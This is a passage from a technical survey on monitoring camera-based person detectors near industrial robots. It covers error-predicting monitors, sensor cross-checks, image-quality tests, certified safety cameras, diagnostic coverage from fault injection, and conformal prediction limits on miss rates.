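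The researchers trained and tested TRIM on the nuScenes driving dataset. They counted a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours, using the same statistics | 0.617 |
| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 |
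| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 |

The confidence score did worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score and makes these frames seem safer.

Adding earlier frames improved the AUROC only slightly. The choice of layer had a larger effect. A single middle layer reached 0.694, compared with 0.637 for a single late layer. This fits the earlier evidence from detection transformers that traces of missed objects fade as the network processes an image. A version of TRIM also predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones, perhaps partly because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame often misses the same pedestrian in the next.

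TRIM is more likely than KGFP to share the detector's blind spots because all of its information comes from the detector it monitors. Its statistics also summarise whole maps, and a single pedestrian covers only a small part of each. TRIM therefore probably recognises difficult scenes rather than individual missed people. Its labels do not separate pedestrians from lorries, so its AUROC for missed people alone could be higher or lower.

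The small network takes 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract the statistics. The researchers recommend TRIM as a lightweight source of additional evidence rather than as a safety mechanism on its own, because its false-alarm rate rises steeply when it has to catch nearly all errors.

### Looking for body parts

A second model can avoid some of the detector's blind spots by looking for something other than a whole person. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) combines a person detector with a network that finds eight body parts, such as heads, hands and lower legs. The monitor raises an alarm for a missed person when a body part overlaps too little with every reported person. In the robot cell, a pair of legs visible below the conveyor could trigger the alarm even if the person detector reported nobody.

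The researchers compared this check with two alternatives. One used a second, independently trained person detector instead of the body-part network. The other used a single network trained to find both people and body parts. They tested all three checks with three detector designs on 11,691 COCO images, leaving out people who appeared very small. Each cell in the table gives the share of images with a missed person that the monitor flagged, then the share of images without a missed person that it flagged.

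| Detector design | Second person detector | Separate body-part network | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% / 0.7% | 44% / 6.3% | 52% / 4.5% |
| YOLOX | 20% / 1.3% | 40% / 2.7% | 45% / 3.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% / 0.3% | 42% / 5.6% | 52% / 6.2% |

The second person detector flagged at most a fifth of the images with misses. This is strong evidence that two networks trained separately on the same images for the same task tend to miss the same people. But part of the difference may come from the alarm rule. If two workers stand close together, a box around the missed worker's whole body may overlap the reported worker's box too much to trigger an alarm, while a box around one hand may overlap little enough to trigger it.

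For each monitor, Schwaiger and colleagues subtracted the number of false body parts from the number of missed people it caught. With Cascade R-CNN, this difference was 1,079 for the body-part network and 119 for the second person detector, a ratio of about nine. The number of missed people did not fall to a ninth, despite the abstract's claim that body parts reduce missed people "by factors of up to 9". More than half of the images with misses still went unflagged.

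The single network flagged slightly more of its own misses than the separate body-part network did, even though its two tasks share most of their computation. So looking for different things seems to matter more here than using separate networks. But a single network is more vulnerable to other failures, since a memory fault could stop it from finding either the person or the body parts.

On PASCAL VOC, a different set of photographs, the separate body-part network flagged 33% to 43% of the images in which the person detector had missed someone, so its advantage carried over to new images. It would still fail along with the person detector when a worker is in darkness or wears a protective suit that hides the shape of the limbs.

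### More cameras and a motion detector

Fraunhofer IKS, where most of the body-part researchers worked, has also published a white paper about a robot arm in a production hall. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, recommend combining different sensors and algorithms, including some that do not use machine learning. They identify three main causes of misses and choose a different remedy for each:

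- Occlusion: three ceiling cameras view the area from different angles, so a worker hidden from one may be visible to another.
- Unusual postures: a conventional motion detector acts as a fallback when the learned detector fails to recognise someone.
- Unexpected clothing: developers add more varied people and protective gear to the training images.

The three cameras help when a worker is hard to detect from one angle, but they help less when the worker's posture is unusual from every angle, because the same kind of detector processes all three views.

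Motion detection looks for changes between images and does not need to recognise a human shape, so it could respond to a crouching worker who is moving. It could miss a worker who is lying unconscious and still beside the conveyor. Automated guided vehicles and the robot arm also move, so the system must distinguish their motion from a person's to avoid needless stops. The white paper does not measure how many missed people the extra cameras or the motion detector catch.

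It does give a miss rate for the learned detector. On 2,520 deliberately difficult frames, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or 25.2%. The researchers set their target at performance level b, which permits fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and calculated how many consecutive frames the system would have to combine:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9

This calculation compares a probability per group of frames with a frequency per hour. At six approaches an hour, the probability of a miss per approach must be below 10⁻⁵ / 6, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (about one in 600,000). Nine frames give a miss probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is still too high, so the system would need ten frames even under ideal conditions.

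A more serious problem is that Kurzidem and colleagues state that their result holds only if the detector's errors in successive frames are independent and there are no systematic errors. Their examples of misses include someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone hidden behind a box they are carrying. Successive frames of such scenes look nearly identical, so combining them adds little.

### Comparing a camera with lidar

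A second sensor provides a more independent view than another frame from the same camera. Lidar supplies its own light, for example, so it can measure a worker's position in the dark. A consistency monitor compares the objects each sensor's software reports and raises an alarm if they don't match.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built such a monitor for a model car. It checks only objects in a zone around the car that depends on factors such as speed and steering angle. For each object, it compares the class, distance, width and height from both systems. The object lists count as consistent if the differences are below set limits.

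The camera and lidar systems' lists are also consistent if both are empty, so the monitor raises no alarm when both systems miss someone. A shared miss is more likely if the systems share components, and both of the car's systems used the same network design, YOLO Nano, to find objects. The camera system also took its distances from the lidar sensor, so an error in those distances could affect both lists.

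Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary car. When only the lidar system detected a wooden dummy inside the zone, the monitor raised an alarm. It correctly raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the zone or when both systems detected a traffic light inside it. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't measure the monitor's recall or false-alarm rate.

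A simpler comparison can fail even when the two systems make different errors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tests monitors for a simulated self-driving car. Its check for missed objects compares only the number of objects that two sensors report. Suppose a worker stands beside a coat rack. The lidar system reports the worker, while the camera system misses the worker and reports the coat rack as a person. Both report one object, so the check passes. Other tests in the same monitor compare the positions and classes of matched objects, and might reveal the error if the worker and the coat rack are far enough apart.

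### Which system is wrong?

If a camera and a lidar disagree about whether someone is in the cell, comparing their outputs does not show which is right. Antonante and colleagues study this problem with a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The method builds on 1960s research into computers with several processors. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, says the main difficulty is that several faulty processors can give wrong results that agree.

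Suppose the robot cell also has a radar system and a worker is present. Each pair of systems has a test that fails when only one of the two reports the worker.

| Systems that miss the worker | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
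| All three | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If only the camera system misses the worker, both tests that involve it fail, which identifies the fault. But the results are the same whether the radar system alone misses the worker or the camera and lidar systems both do. A majority vote would then reject the radar system, even when it is the only one that is right. The robot should therefore stop after any failed test. Identifying the faulty system matters only if the factory wants to continue production without it.

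Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active faults, provided there are no more than κ of them. For comparisons between pairs that may pass when both members are faulty, one requirement is:

κ ≤ (n − 1) / 2

Here n is the number of possible faults. If two systems have one possible fault each, κ is 0, so comparing them cannot identify even a single fault. Three systems can identify one fault and five can identify two, if there are enough tests between them.

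Real tests can also fail by mistake or overlook a fault, so the researchers developed a probabilistic version. For two active faults, which a test detects with probabilities p₁ and p₂, one of their models gives:

P(test passes) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If both probabilities are 90%, the model predicts that the test will pass only 1% of the time when both faults are present. This fits poorly when two sensors miss the same worker, because their outputs agree and the comparison passes. The researchers report that the model worked well in their simulations, but it is unsuitable for estimating how often a comparison catches shared misses.

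They also derive an upper limit on how many faults a monitor will misjudge on average, based on its errors in a test. With 95% confidence, the limit exceeds the measured average by:

N × √(ln 40 / (2 × number of test cases))

N is the number of possible faults, which is 16 in the simulated car. With 100,000 independent test cases, the margin is 0.07, so even a monitor that made no errors in the test could misjudge one fault in about every 15 checks. This limit is deliberately conservative and covers errors of every kind, so the true rate may be far lower. But it is too loose to support a claim as demanding as one dangerous miss in about 600,000 approaches, the limit calculated above for performance level b.

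Comparing the detector's outputs over time is another way to find a miss. Antonante and colleagues suggest checking that an object does not disappear unless it leaves the sensor's field of view. If an operator walks into the robot cell upright and then crouches beside the conveyor, the detector may report the operator at first and then lose them. That disappearance could trigger an alarm even if every sensor system misses the crouching operator. The check would not help with someone who was already crouching when the system started, because the detector would never have reported that person.

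## Which failures do image-quality and sensor-health checks catch?

If the camera above the robot cell freezes, a second network doesn't help, because both networks process the same outdated picture of an empty floor. Image-quality and sensor-health checks test the camera and its pictures rather than estimate whether the detector has found everyone. The table lists the main camera faults and a typical test for each.

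| Fault | How the system could miss a worker | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, lost or late frames | The picture dates from before the worker arrived | Number and time-stamp every frame, and check that the number rises and the picture is recent |
| Corrupted data | Noise replaces part of the picture | Recalculate a checksum and compare it with the one the camera sent |
| Dead pixels or rows | The worker falls in a gap | Look for pixels that never change |
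| Wrong exposure | The worker merges with a black or white area | Measure average brightness |
| Blur | The outline disappears | Measure the amount of edges |
| Dirt or condensation | A patch hides the worker | Run a dirt classifier, or compare the background with a stored picture |
| Blocked lens | Nothing in the cell is visible | Check brightness, edges and reference markers |
| Moved camera | The worker seems farther from the arm than they are | Check the positions of reference markers |
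| Failed illumination or depth measurement | The sensor has no usable distances | Measure the lamp's current and the distance to a fixed surface |

Frame-number and checksum tests miss a fault that makes the camera put new numbers and checksums on copies of one stored picture. Real pictures always contain a little random noise, so a monitor can also raise an alarm when two successive frames are identical.

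### How three of the tests work

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe a monitor for air taxis that measures image sharpness. The software converts the image to grey values from 0 to 255 and applies a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness. A pixel counts as an edge if the filter's output is at least 25, and the sharpness value is the share of pixels that are edges.

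In its simplest form, the filter adds a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. Suppose the floor has a grey value of 60 and a pallet 140. For a floor pixel right beside the pallet, the output is 60 + 60 + 60 + 140 − 240 = 80, which counts as an edge. If blur spreads the same step evenly over eight pixels, the output is at most 10 and the edge is not counted. A bare floor also has few edges, so a developer has to set the threshold for each scene.

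A learned dirt classifier is a small neural network that finds dirt on a camera lens. To train it, developers take pictures through lenses with dust, oil or water drops on them and mark the dirty areas by hand. In operation, the software might divide a picture of 640 by 480 pixels into 48 square tiles, and the network would estimate the probability of dirt in each one. Dirt stays in the same tile while people and vehicles move, so averaging each tile's estimates over several minutes removes many false alarms. The averaging also delays the alarm, which matters little for slowly settling dust but a great deal for a splash of oil. Because the classifier is learned, it can also fail on kinds of dirt absent from its training pictures.

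The marker check is plain geometry. Installers fix a few high-contrast markers to the floor, and the software stores their positions in the picture. For a camera that looks straight down, a shift in the picture corresponds to this distance on the floor:

floor distance = shift in pixels × camera height / focal length in pixels

For a camera at a height of 4 metres with a focal length of 600 pixels, a 12-pixel shift makes the system misplace everyone by 8 centimetres. If the separation distance allows 5 centimetres for such errors, the alarm must go off at a shift of 7 pixels. A knock to the camera moves all the markers, whereas a worker standing on a marker hides only that one, so the monitor could tolerate one missing marker for a few seconds.

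### What certified safety cameras check

SICK's *V200 Work Station Extended, V300 Work Station Extended* (2016) is a manual that describes two safety cameras that apply the marker principle to the whole edge of the protected area. The camera views a strip of reflective tape on the sides opposite it, across an opening of at most 1.5 by 1.5 metres. During set-up, the camera stores the shape of the tape in about 30 seconds. After that, it switches off its safety outputs whenever something interrupts that shape.

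A hand in the opening stops the machine by hiding part of the tape. A cloth over the lens or a knock to the camera should also stop it, since either would hide or shift the tape. The system therefore does not need to distinguish a person from a fault. A learned detector gives the same output for a covered lens as for an empty floor, so the designer has to add a separate test for a covered lens.

The data sheet also matches the ISO 13849-1 rule that a Category 2 system must be tested 100 times as often as demands occur. The camera tests itself 50 times a second, or 3,000 times a minute, and SICK permits at most 30 demands a minute.

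A newer device, the time-of-flight camera that SICK describes as the first of its kind to reach PL c, checks more conditions. SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024), its operating instructions, includes these:

| Condition | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Dirt on the front screens | A warning light, then an error that switches off all safety outputs |
| An object within 50 mm of the camera | A near-range warning |
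| Too much or too little light, dust or reflectors | An "invalid measurement", which can switch off a safety output |
| Temperature outside the permitted range | A warning or an error |
| Several warnings together for more than a second | An error |
| A background that differs from a stored contour | The safety outputs switch off |
| A short circuit at a safety output | An error, found with test pulses about four times a second |

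The stored contour is optional and suits fixed installations like the robot cell. A person in front of the background changes the measured distances, which stops the machine. SICK notes that the same function can reveal dirt on the front screens.

Regular manual tests supplement the automatic ones. At least once a year, a qualified person must place a test object in the protected area and check that the camera detects it. For whole-body detection, the object is a matt black cylinder 200 mm in diameter. SICK also recommends checking daily for scratched screens, loose cables and a changed camera angle. The cylinder would not work for a learned person detector, which should ignore cylinders. The yearly test for such a detector would have to use people, or realistic dummies, in the postures that occur in the cell.

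According to the data sheet, an even layer of dirt can reach 20% without reducing the camera's ability to detect objects. A manufacturer can establish such a limit because dirt weakens the returning light, and a test can show whether the camera still measures the black cylinder. The figure applies only to uniform dirt, and a small, dense splash could hide someone even if most of the screen is clean. A similar limit for a neural network would also depend on the worker's posture, clothing and background.

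Some optical weaknesses have no automatic test. Shiny surfaces can deflect the light of SICK's certified V200 and V300 so that the devices fail to identify an object. SICK controls this functional insufficiency with a workplace rule that prohibits such surfaces in the protected area.

IEC 61496 is the standard for equipment that detects people without contact, such as light curtains and safety cameras. Part 4-2 (IEC, 2022) covers cameras that watch a reference pattern. It applies only to devices that supply their own light, and it excludes the additional requirements for complex classification. Part 4-3 (IEC, 2022) covers stereo cameras, which calculate distance from two viewpoints, when they are designed to detect people or parts of people. An ordinary camera that relies on the hall's lighting and a neural network fits neither description.

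Connecting the network to a certified camera does not by itself solve this. The safeVisionary2 has a data output that could supply distance images to a person detector, but in a separate technical document, *safeVisionary2* (2023), SICK requires anyone who uses this output in a safety function to define and implement additional measures. The camera's PL c therefore does not extend to a detector that runs on its data.

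### From injected faults to a coverage figure

Diagnostic coverage suits camera faults better than detector errors, because engineers can list the faults, cause them on purpose and count how many the tests detect. Part 4-3 in its 2015 edition (IEC, 2015), since replaced, had a mandatory annex listing single faults in the electrical equipment. Sensor makers also publish coverage figures. For a small laser sensor, Pepperl+Fuchs (2014) reports a mean time to dangerous failure of 550 years and a diagnostic coverage of 60%. This amounts to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, of which 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ remain undetected.

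Engineers could test the camera in the robot cell by replaying old frames, blackening rows of pixels, locking the exposure, unscrewing the lens, tilting the camera, unplugging the lamp and sticking dirty films over the lens. They would inject each fault 100 times in different variants and count it as detected only if the arm reached its safe state in time. The results and hourly rates below are invented. The first six rates add up to 0.4 × 10⁻⁶, the value assumed for the camera in the first worked example.

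| Fault | Dangerous failures per hour (10⁻⁶) | Detected out of 100 | Detected failures per hour (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or lost frames | 0.10 | 100 | 0.100 |
| Dead pixels or rows | 0.05 | 90 | 0.045 |
| Wrong exposure | 0.05 | 96 | 0.048 |
| Blur from a loose lens | 0.05 | 80 | 0.040 |
| Moved camera | 0.05 | 98 | 0.049 |
| Failed illumination | 0.10 | 99 | 0.099 |
| Dirt or condensation | 9.60 | 70 | 6.720 |
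| Total | 10.00 | 633 of 700 | 7.101 |

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is low, at 7.1 / 10.0, or 71%. The tests detected 633 of the 700 injected faults, or 90%, which would be medium coverage, but DC weights faults by how often they occur. Dirt is by far the most frequent fault, and the tests detect it less reliably than the others. Without dirt, the DC would be 95%.

The DC understates the benefit of daily cleaning. If cleaning made dangerous dirt ten times rarer, the rate of undetected failures would fall by almost 90%, but the DC would rise only to 77%.

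Fault injection is also much faster. Engineers can freeze the picture 300 times in a day or two, whereas in the earlier example it took 5.7 years to record 299 natural misses by the detector.

Dirt fits the method least well. A chip maker can estimate how often a memory cell fails, but the rate of dirt depends on the hall, the season and the cleaning rota. Its thickness also varies, so the engineers have to decide how much counts as a dangerous failure. If they inject dust and the hall produces oil mist, the true share may be far from 70%. Popov and Strigini warn about this mismatch between injected and real faults.

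The table leaves out combinations, such as slight blur in slightly poor light, where each test's score stays just below its threshold. It also has no row for a worker the detector misses in a perfect picture.

### People on the landing site

The DLR monitor protects a detector that looks for people while an air taxi descends towards its landing site. If anyone is there, the aircraft must not land. The detector is YOLOv7-tiny, a small network that Torens and colleagues trained on aerial photographs. One part of the monitor checks the flight conditions:

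| Condition | Permitted range | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | From higher up, a person covers fewer pixels |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Faster flight can blur the picture |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | People look different from the side |
| Position | Inside mapped boundaries | The background stays uniform |

A second part measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, the same four properties as in the runway study by Dario and colleagues. It can compare them with fixed limits, or use the Mahalanobis distance to compare them with their distribution in the training images. The system treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if neither part finds a problem.

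A drone with a downward-facing camera flew over an airfield twelve times, with mannequins in place of people. From these flights, 587 randomly chosen pictures containing 684 objects to find were labelled. Over all flights, the detector had a recall of 51% and a precision of 74%. Among pictures taken within the limits for height, speed and angle, recall was 87% and precision was 96%.

The detector missed about 335 mannequins in total. By the same calculation as for KGFP, at most 0.51 / 0.87, or 59%, of the mannequins were in accepted pictures. The detector missed 13% of these, or at most about 52. The flight-condition checks therefore rejected pictures containing at least 283 of the 335 missed mannequins, an estimated monitor recall of at least 84%.

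This is high for such simple checks, largely because six of the twelve flights broke the limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An air taxi in regular service would rarely break them, so most of its misses would be like the 13% that the checks do not catch. The rejected pictures also contained at least 41% of all the mannequins, including some that the detector had found.

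The improvement came from height, speed and angle, not from image quality. The researchers tested the image measurements separately on the last flight, with three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed. Sharpness, measured by the amount of edges, never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison pictures, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The flight's planned height, speed and angle were all within the limits, so only the sharpness measurement could have revealed the tape.

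One kind of blur on one flight is a narrow test. The runway monitor did not respond to frosted-glass blur, perhaps because frosted glass scrambles neighbouring pixels and so leaves many of the abrupt changes in brightness that tape smooths out.

The DLR system was also a demonstration rather than a safety function. Torens and colleagues ran the detector and the monitor on the same onboard computer and did not connect the monitor to the autopilot.

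In a factory, the camera's height and angle are fixed, but other conditions are just as easy to check. The monitor can read a signal from the light switch or a steam valve without analyzing the image. The most useful signal might be the switch that puts the cell into maintenance mode. In the earlier maintenance-week example, a rule that stops the arm in maintenance mode would cover every case where the detector missed a crouching worker, none of which a brightness or sharpness test would flag.

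### Clear pictures with missed people

Even within its limits, the DLR detector missed about one mannequin in eight. They all stood on base plates, so the test did not include anyone crouching or lying down. When a worker crouches beside the conveyor, the image stays as sharp and well exposed as before, and every sensor test passes.

Such misses can be far more frequent than camera faults. In the ordinary-production example, the detector missed 0.012 people per hour, or 12,000 × 10⁻⁶. The camera faults in the injection table add up to 10 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If an engineer combined both in a single fraction, detecting every camera fault would cover less than 0.1% of the total. A monitor can therefore achieve a high DC for the camera and still catch almost none of the missed people.

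A check can also make the opposite error and cause a needless stop, since a detector may still find everyone through a thin film of dust. The alarm threshold has to lie between images like that and images in which the detector finds nobody, such as the darkest ones in AegisBench.

Developers can test how much darkness or blur makes the detector miss people. They take recordings in which it finds the workers, darken or blur them step by step, and note the level at which it starts to miss someone. They should do this separately for upright, crouching and half-hidden workers, since the detector will probably first miss the people who were hardest to detect in a clear picture. The alarm then has to go off before the detector starts to miss workers in the most sensitive group.

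## Can conformal prediction guarantee a maximum miss rate?

Every monitor described so far needs an alarm threshold, which developers usually find by trial on recorded images. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates a threshold from examples with known answers and limits how often that threshold will fail on a similar new case. It works with any detector, even one with badly calibrated scores. The developer chooses a maximum miss rate, α, and the method calculates how low the detector's score threshold must be to stay within that rate.

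The resulting limit applies to the average miss rate over cases that resemble the recorded ones, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss the same worker every day.

### Setting the threshold from recorded people

The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled images and uses them only to choose the threshold. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, describe the general procedure. Applied to missed people, it has five steps:

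1. Run the detector on images of n people and find the highest-scoring box that matches each person.
2. Subtract that score from 1. Someone with a score of 0.9 gets the value 0.1, and someone with no matching box gets an infinite value.
3. Sort the values from smallest to largest.
4. Take the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. In operation, report every box for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the cut-off.

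With 1,000 people and an α of 1%, the position is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, which rounds up to 991. If the 991st value is 0.94, the detector must report every box that scores at least 0.06. At that threshold it misses nine of the 1,000 recorded people.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the recorded people and the next one could have come in any order with equal probability. The next person's value is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined list. The detector misses them only if their value lands in one of the last ten, so:

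P(the detector misses the next person) ≤ 10 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999%

This probability is over the random draw of all 1,001 people together. If many factories each recorded 1,000 people and then tested one more, their detectors would on average miss at most 1% of the additional people.

A single factory has only one set of recorded people, and its own miss rate can be higher than 1%. If the people are independent and no two have the same value, the true miss rate is above 1% for 46% of such sets and about 1.6% or higher for about one set in 20. A cautious developer could use the 996th value instead of the 991st, which keeps the true rate below 1% with more than 95% confidence. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) mentions an established algorithm for choosing such a position in the sorted list.

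### Too few people, or people without a box

Stricter limits need more recordings. For an α of 0.01%, the formula applied to 1,000 people gives position 1,001, which does not exist. The position exists only if:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The table gives the minimum for several limits, including the two derived earlier for performance levels b and d. The assumed rate is six approaches an hour, 24 hours a day, with one person per approach.

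| Maximum miss rate | People needed | Time to record them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 600,000 (PL b) | 599,999 | 11 years |
| 1 in 6 million (PL d) | 5,999,999 | 114 years |

At these minimum numbers, the cut-off equals the value of the person in the recordings who was hardest to detect. If the detector produced no box for that person, the cut-off is infinite.

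More recordings do not help if the detector too often produces no candidate box for a person. With 1,000 people and an α of 1%, the 991st value is finite only if at most nine people lack a matching box. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of the pedestrians in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study even at a score threshold of zero, so it could not meet this limit at any threshold. The guarantee would then hold only if the system treated every image as if it contained an unreported person, and the arm would never run.

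### Limiting the average share of missed people

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from yes-or-no errors to errors measured on a scale. For person detection, the loss for an image can be the share of the people in it whom the detector misses. The developer lowers the score threshold until:

(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the loss on the next image in the worst case, where the detector misses everyone in it. With 1,000 images and an α of 1%, the average loss in the recordings can be at most 0.901%. If each image shows one person, this allows nine misses, as before.

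Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, restate the bound on the expected loss for the next image:

α − 2/(n + 1) ≤ expected loss ≤ α

In the example, the expected loss lies between 0.8% and 1%. The lower bound requires an extra condition on how smoothly the losses vary, but it shows that the method is not much stricter than necessary.

The average is over images, so it can differ from an average over people. Suppose half the images show one worker each, and the detector misses 2% of these workers. The other half show nine workers each, and it misses 10% of them. The average loss per image is 6%, but the detector misses 9.2% of all workers.

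Images that contain no object have a larger effect, because both studies by Andéol and co-workers assign them a loss of zero. In a robot cell where someone is present in only 0.5% of the frames, a detector that never reported anyone would have an average loss of 0.5% and would meet a 1% limit. The developer must therefore calibrate on images that contain people or, better, on people's approaches to the robot arm.

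The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A loss that counts only missed people meets this condition, because lowering the score threshold only adds boxes, but a loss that also counts needless stops does not. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) tested a combined loss on COCO and found that the standard method exceeded its target in about 48% of random splits. That figure alone is weak evidence of failure, because a method that meets its target only on average can exceed it in nearly half of all splits even when the condition holds.

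### Calibrating the alarm instead of the detector

A developer can also leave the detector's threshold alone and apply the same idea to the monitor. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for robot warning systems. They use only examples of unsafe situations, which here would be approaches in which the detector missed someone. The monitor gives each of these M misses a safety score. In operation, it stays silent only if the new situation has a higher safety score than nearly all the recorded misses. If "nearly all" means a share of 1 − ε, then:

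P(no alarm, given a miss) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

This directly limits 1 minus the monitor's recall. To guarantee a recall of 90%, the developer needs more than nine misses, and for 99%, more than 99. The earlier tests of a monitor needed 29 and 299 misses because they gave 95% confidence about one particular monitor, whereas this guarantee again holds on average over possible recordings. In the earlier example, a detector retrained every month would supply about four misses between updates, which is only enough to guarantee a recall of less than 80%.

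Luo and colleagues compare their method with a standard statistical bound, which would need about 600 unsafe examples to limit missed alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. They consider about 30 sufficient for their own method. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a developer who sets the threshold at the hardest to flag of 59 independent misses also has 95% confidence in a 5% limit, by the earlier formula for testing a monitor.

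A test of the method used recorded car journeys and a program that predicted where other road users would go. The alarm had to warn when another road user would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes dataset, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

In a second test, the alarm had to predict when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object:

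| Safety score | Limit on missed alarms | Missed alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a successful grip | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Predicted chance of a successful grip | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random numbers | Several | Within the limit | 90–95% |

An alarm driven by random numbers stayed within the guaranteed miss rate by going off almost all the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a monitor can recognise misses, and only the false-alarm rate shows whether its signal is useful. Having too few recorded misses can also cause frequent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that, with M recorded misses and a miss-rate limit of ε, the false-alarm rate of any alarm of this type can be forced up to 1 − (M + 1)ε. With 30 recorded misses and a 1% limit, that is 69%.

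They also argue that missed alarms rarely cluster, because their rate varied little between 100 random splits of the data. At a target of 6%, they report a variance of 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Small test sets probably explain much of this variation, but the rate at an individual site could still be considerably higher than 6%.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applied a related method to a quadcopter. Each of 20 repetitions used 25 new unsafe flights, and the error rate on 500 test flights stayed within the guarantee. Adding safe flights to the calculation reduced false alarms, so recordings in which nothing went wrong are also worth keeping.

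### Results for object detectors

Some conformal guarantees for detectors exclude missed objects. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) enlarges each reported box until it is likely to contain the whole signal, but its guarantee covers only signals the detector has found. In the later railway study, YOLOv5m needed the smallest enlargement by this measure, partly because it reported so few boxes, but it ranked last when Andéol and colleagues also counted missed signals.

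That study used 3,414 images from videos of French railway lines. The method kept the score threshold at 0.3 and enlarged the boxes. The target was that, on average, at most 10% of the signals in an image would not be fully covered. For two detectors not trained on railway images, no enlargement was enough. Enlarging boxes cannot help in an image that has none. After training on railway images, YOLOv5m reached the target, but only with boxes about 13 times as wide and as tall. A missed signal counted as covered if the enlarged box of another signal included it.

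Andéol and colleagues also describe an earlier pedestrian study by de Grancey and colleagues, which counted an image as correct if the boxes fully covered at least 75% of its pedestrians. A detector could therefore miss one person in every group of four, and the image would still count as correct.

The 2025 study by Andéol and colleagues calibrated the score threshold itself on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. Its loss functions compare only the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so a false box can cancel out a missed worker. Reaching the 2% target took an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image with a DETR detector.

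Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, come closest to measuring misses. They required each box to match a real road user in position and type, and set a limit of 20%. They ran the YOLOv8x detector on traffic images from DAWN, which shows fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, which includes day and night.

| Study and data | Error | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
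| Andéol and colleagues, railway signals | Signals not fully covered | 10% | 9–12% |
| Andéol and colleagues, COCO | Too few boxes | 2% | 1.8–1.9% |
| Taylor and colleagues, DAWN, one threshold per weather type | Missed road users | 20% | 18.8–19.4% |
| Taylor and colleagues, DAWN in fog, one threshold for all weather | Missed road users | 20% | 25.1% |
| Taylor and colleagues, BDD100K at night, threshold from clear days | Missed road users | 20% | 28–36% |

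The method keeps the miss rate close to its target when the calibration and test images share the same conditions, but not when they differ. In fog, the miss rate with the shared threshold exceeded 20% in 98% of 200 random splits, so chance does not explain the result. A separate threshold for night images brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. The detector failed to find 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold, so a limit much below 20% would often have been impossible to meet.

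These targets are much looser than those of functional safety. A 2% limit allows one miss in 50, compared with one in six million for PL d. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues wrote that conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach a sufficiently low risk.

Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing how many false boxes, λ, to accept to avoid one miss, instead of choosing a miss rate. The system then keeps every box whose estimated probability of being real is at least 1 / (1 + λ), which is 9.1% for a λ of 10. But in fog, 17% of the boxes near that limit were real, so the estimate was too low and the system would discard boxes it should keep. A conformal guarantee on top of this rule is still at the planning stage.

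### Exchangeability on the factory floor

A robot cell can break the assumption of exchangeability in several ordinary ways.

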